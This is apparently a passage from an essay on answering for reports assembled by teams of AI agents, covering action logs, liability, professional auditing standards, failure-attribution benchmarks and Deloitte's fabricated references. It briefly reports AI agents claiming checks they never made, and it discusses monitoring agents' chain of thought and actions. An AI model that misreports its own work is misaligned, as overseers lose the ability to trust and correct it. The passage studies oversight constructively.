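A worker on the compliance report is unlikely to be sabotaging it deliberately. If it misreads a clause, it has no reason to hide the mistake, and its written reasoning may well show which words it got wrong. That reasoning is weaker evidence that the worker did what it describes, since some agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs claimed checks they had never made.

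A log of actions is better evidence for that purpose. The software around the model can record every file the model opens, every search it runs and every result it gets back, whatever the model writes about them. If the log shows that the worker on the 140th fragment never received any text from its contract, the fragment has no support, however careful the reasoning sounds. A short program could check all 200 fragments this way, and running it would cost almost nothing. The company must keep the log where the agents can't change it, and the log must also cover the surrounding software, which can alter or replace an answer too.

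OpenAI uses both kinds of record. Internally, it monitors everything Astra does, including the chain of thought. It has also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It also says the Astra results show the need for ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

An action log can show that a worker received the right document, but not that the worker understood it. In the deletion request example, the log would show two workers opening the right files and copying the right numbers.

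## What it takes to answer for the assembled output

Suppose the example compliance report states that a supplier deletes customer records after 30 days. The contract actually gives the supplier until 30 days after the contract ends, which may be years away, and a regulator asks how the mistake happened. To answer for the report, someone must be able to explain where the fault arose and why the system did the work as it did, and must have the authority to change the system.

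A final reviewer who opens the contract can identify the wrong sentence but can't tell from it which step caused the error. The worker may have overlooked the condition, the planner may have asked only for a number of days, or the model that joined the fragments may have cut the condition to save space. Each mistake would produce the same sentence, but the developer would have to change a different prompt to fix it.

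The reviewer can sometimes justify a statement without knowing how the system produced it. If the regulator asks whether the retention period is correct, the reviewer can point to the contract. But if the regulator asks why the company examined only 40 of its 60 contracts, someone needs to know what the planner did and what instructions it had.

Authority depends on a person's job, not on how much they can see. A reviewer who can block the report may not be allowed to change the prompts, and a manager who can change every prompt may not know which one to change. Deming's common causes are a problem for both, since the reviewer can't remove them and the manager can't identify them from a single bad sentence.

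### Making the assembler pay

A defender of final review can reply that society doesn't need the explanation as long as the right party pays. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm must pay for it, however careful they were. The company that assembled the report would pay for every escape, so it would look for the cheapest way to prevent them. That might be a check on each fragment, a better final reviewer or a decision to turn the job down. Officials wouldn't have to write rules about prompts and handoffs, which would probably be out of date within a year. A company that kept paying for the same fault would also have a strong reason to trace it.

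Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out when this reasoning holds. The choice between liability and regulation depends on four things:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it would face a suit at all
- what each system costs to administer

Knowledge and administrative costs usually favour liability. A company tends to know its own system better than a regulator does, and courts are needed only when somebody sues. The other two considerations favour regulation, because they can let a company pay for less harm than it causes.

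A company with $1 million in assets might sell a safety analysis that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, so a $5,000 check that removed the risk would be well worth its price. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1,000 and it saves money by skipping the check. Insurance would help up to the policy limit, but the company's process would still matter because the insurer would probably want to know how it makes its analyses before setting a premium.

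The chance of avoiding a lawsuit matters even when the sums are small. At the prices used earlier for the compliance report, checking every fragment saved the company money if an escape cost it more than $320. Suppose an escape does $2,000 of harm to other people. If fewer than 16% of such escapes lead to a successful claim for the full amount, the company is better off without the checks.

A rate that low is plausible for a report of this kind. A customer whose records a supplier kept too long may never find out, and is even less likely to connect the delay with a sentence in a compliance report. Under strict liability, the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to show what caused the harm. The company may also want to charge part of the bill to a contractor whose agents wrote some of the fragments, and for that it would need a record of who wrote what. Liability therefore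 works better when people can trace faults.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because the regulator knows too little about the risk and the threat of a suit is too weak. Using both is generally better. In the working-paper version of the comparison, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints in important respects. In these activities, one accident can do more harm than a company can pay for, or victims struggle to identify the source.

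### Auditors, drug makers and lawyers

Auditors divide large jobs much as a planner does. When a company has subsidiaries in several countries, local firms called component auditors may examine the separate accounts, and a group auditor signs one opinion on the combined accounts. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, publishes the rules for this work in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised), Special Considerations*. National bodies issue their own versions, including the FRC's current British standard, *ISA (UK) 600* (2025), and Australia's, which AUASB (2022) issued as a legislative instrument.

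A group auditor can't just read the combined accounts and sign. The FRC's *ISA UK 600 Exposure Draft* explains that a component auditor may miss a misstatement and the group auditor may then miss it too. The draft therefore requires the group auditor to be sufficiently involved in the component auditors' work and emphasises communication in both directions. Rereading the totals would be a poor substitute, because a false figure from one subsidiary can go unnoticed in a sum.

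The wording of the audit report shows who answers for the result. The ISCA's *Conforming Amendments to AGSs as a Result of SSA 600 (Revised)*, which applies Singapore's version of the standard, makes group auditors responsible for the direction, supervision and "review" of the audit work, where the earlier wording was "performance". They may therefore delegate most of the work, but they remain solely responsible for the opinion. A company that followed this model for its compliance report would brief the workers, approve the way the planner divided the contracts, and examine the evidence behind selected fragments, without having to redo all 200.

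Federal regulations hold American drug manufacturers to a stricter rule, requiring a high degree of assurance that every product has the properties it should. *Process Validation*, a 2011 guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how they can meet this requirement. A manufacturer collects evidence, from design through commercial production, that its process can consistently deliver a good product. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the regulations.

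According to *Guidance for Industry*, the FDA's 2008 draft of the same text, quality can't be adequately assured "merely by in-process and finished-product inspection or testing". Manufacturers must also design it into the product and control each step. This counts against relying on fragment checks as well as final review, since a fragment check is a form of in-process inspection.

Part of the reason is that many tests destroy the tablet, so a laboratory can test only a sample. If 1% of the tablets in a large batch are bad, a random sample of 30 will contain no bad ones about 74% of the time (0.99^30). A reviewer can read every page of a report without destroying it, so the comparison with drugs is a weaker argument against final review. Validation also requires a process that runs repeatedly, and a one-off report is produced only once.

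The rules for American lawyers come closest to accepting final review. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists the opinion's main subjects, including competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts and supervision. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who opens every case cited in a brief and confirms that it supports the argument can sign the brief without knowing how the software found the cases.

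Reading the brief would not, however, reveal a breach of confidentiality. If an assistant pasted a client's secrets into a public chatbot, the lawyer has failed the client even if the brief is flawless. The opinion therefore also calls for managers to set clear policies on the use of AI, and for supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that staff meet their professional obligations.

These professions seem to require more knowledge of the process when less can be checked from the finished work. A lawyer can look up a citation, an auditor can recover only some of what went into a total, and a drug inspector who tests a sample learns little about the other tablets. The compliance report's quotations from contracts can be looked up like the citations in a brief, but its claim that the company found no other breaches is more like an auditor's total.

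### Tracing a failure to one step

A group auditor with a question can telephone the component auditor. A developer with a failed team of agents has to read the log or ask a model to read it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a test of how well models do this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human experts identified the *decisive error*, defined as follows for agent i acting at step t:

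Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting that action would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

If several actions have a Δ of 1, the earliest counts as the decisive error. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying these errors in the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

The best method in 2025 for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best at finding the exact step, at 14.2%. Models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step. On the longest logs, with around 100 steps or more, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

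The latest results, from October 2026, are much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked current models directly. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method called EMFA around the older GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two parts of Who&When, one with logs of up to ten steps and the other with logs of up to 130:

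| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

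The rows aren't strictly comparable. Judging by their percentages, the directly prompted models appear to have been tested on only 28 of the long logs, where one more correct answer adds 3.6 points. Even so, the best current models find the exact step in about half of the short logs and at most two-fifths of the long ones. For long runs, a developer who rewrote the step the model picked would usually rewrite the wrong one.

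EMFA improves on a plain request by working backwards from the step where the failure became visible, mapping which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without progress. It uses the map and the loops to pick at most four suspect steps, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. When Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the suspect steps without the map or the loops, accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on short logs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on long ones.

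Zheng and colleagues think models' internal activations contain information about mistakes that the models' answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. With one model of 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the mistaken step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The classifier's score may overstate how much information the activations contain. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that scores on such tests depend heavily on where in the log the labelled mistakes tend to fall, so a classifier trained on those labels could partly be learning positions. A company that rents its model usually can't use this method, because it can't read the activations.

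Tests with planted faults can also mislead. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that used only the words in the log was right on 65.7% of planted failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On natural failures, the classifier was right on 20.0% and GPT-4.1 on 54.5%. The classifier had apparently learned what a planted fault looks like. A company that tests tracing tools by planting faults in its own agents could easily choose the wrong one.

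Inaccurate tracing can still reveal patterns across many failures. On the long logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, despite being wrong about many individual runs. A developer could use this result to decide whose prompt to examine first, but it would not help the company tell a regulator what went wrong with the 140th fragment.

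### The records that tracing needs

Many systems record only what each agent wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these records were not enough to trace the failure reliably in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. For example, if a worker reports the wrong retention period, its output doesn't show whether it misread the current contract or correctly read an old one that the planner had sent.

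They assembled 220 failures with much fuller records, which included:

- the original task
- each agent's prompts, tools and configuration, and the design of the system
- everything an agent received at each step, as well as what it produced
- the raw logs of its tools, with inputs, results and errors
- a working copy of the system, so that someone could rerun it from a chosen step

An AI investigator with full records and the correct answer to the task identified the responsible agent 65.9% of the time and the exact step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the information about the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the work raised its accuracy on the step to 33.3%. A company with a disputed report usually doesn't know the correct answer. When the investigator wasn't given that answer and had full records but no reruns, it identified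 the agent 59.1% of the time and the step 26.1% of the time.

Training may also help. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adapted a small open model and the software around it to tasks including this one. The small model then beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points at naming the responsible agent in these 220 failures.

For the compliance report, the company would also have to save the exact version of every contract and log the worker read, since a supplier may replace a document later. Rerunning the system is harder to guarantee. If the provider withdraws the model, the company can still read what happened but can't test what would have happened with a different prompt.

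Even complete records don't settle who is to blame. Suppose a worker invents a retention period, and a verifier whose job is to compare it with the contract approves it. The worker made the decisive error under the definition in Who&When, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the report. Chen and colleagues would assign the decisive error to the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier failed to do its job. Both answers are reasonable, and the choice depends on what the company expected of each agent. The company should set those expectations before anything goes wrong.

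Sometimes no single agent is responsible for a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which an outdated search result leads to a plausible but wrong plan, a worker carries out the plan faithfully, and a competent verifier notices too late. The guide accepts automatic labels for minor faults but recommends that a named person decide whenever a finding would change the repair or assign responsibility within an organisation. That seems right given the accuracy of current tools.

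### Deloitte's fabricated references

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The department had asked for independent advice on whether the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, was working as intended. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references". The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

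According to a journalist's enquiry, found in letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about modular software design. According to the enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

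Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, staff also used AI for two publishing tasks, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. They gave the software a source list, the draft citations and a style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

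A better final check would have caught most of this. A reviewer could have searched a library catalogue for the two books and found nothing, and could have looked for the quotation in the judgment. Checking a report with 150 references would take twelve and a half hours at five minutes per reference. The reviewer would also have to read the sources, because someone who only confirmed that they exist would correct the Carney article's title and leave the citation in.

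The timing of the errors also favours final review. They arose during formatting, so a supervisor could have checked every source during the research and approved a sound list before they appeared. Process supervision would have caught them only if it had also covered footnote formatting, which few people would consider risky.

But no check of the finished report could explain how the false references got there. The analysts might have made up evidence for conclusions they had already reached, or a tool might have garbled genuine sources during formatting. The footnotes would look the same in both cases, though only the first would cast serious doubt on the recommendations. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need the drafts from before the formatting, the source list, and the instructions to and replies from each AI tool.

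Deloitte's account is plausible. According to the enquiry, Burton Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, as one would expect if software had garbled real sources. It's less obvious how formatting alone could attach an article about welfare conditions to a point about software design, although a tool told to complete a citation might have picked it. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, after which the firm said its findings and recommendations stood. The released letters include neither the drafts nor the prompts, so an outsider can't confirm this.

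The department that published the report couldn't explain it either. On the afternoon the enquiry arrived, a deputy secretary emailed Deloitte asking for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause. The client disputed this and said Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but never mentioned AI. Deloitte also acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI use. A reviewer might find every false citation in a report and still have no way to notice that a disclosure was missing.

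The revised report could mislead readers about what caused the errors. Deloitte wrote that it had updated the methodology to record the agreed tool for analysing code, but its list of changes doesn't mention disclosing the AI used for publishing, which had introduced the errors. A reader who sees only one AI tool described may reasonably blame the code analysis, on which some of the findings depend.

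The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because the report had not met professional standards. It could do this without tracing the errors to their source, much as strict liability would allow. But it made the demand only because an expert happened to read the footnotes and recognise that something was wrong. Deloitte's letters also include a standard notice that an approved scheme limits its liability, so the firm would not pay in full for a large enough loss.

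Deloitte could find out what had happened and change how its staff used AI. The department could reject the report and ask for money, but it had no direct authority over how a consultant formatted footnotes. A client can get some of that authority through a contract that requires the firm to disclose every use of AI and keep the drafts and prompts for inspection.
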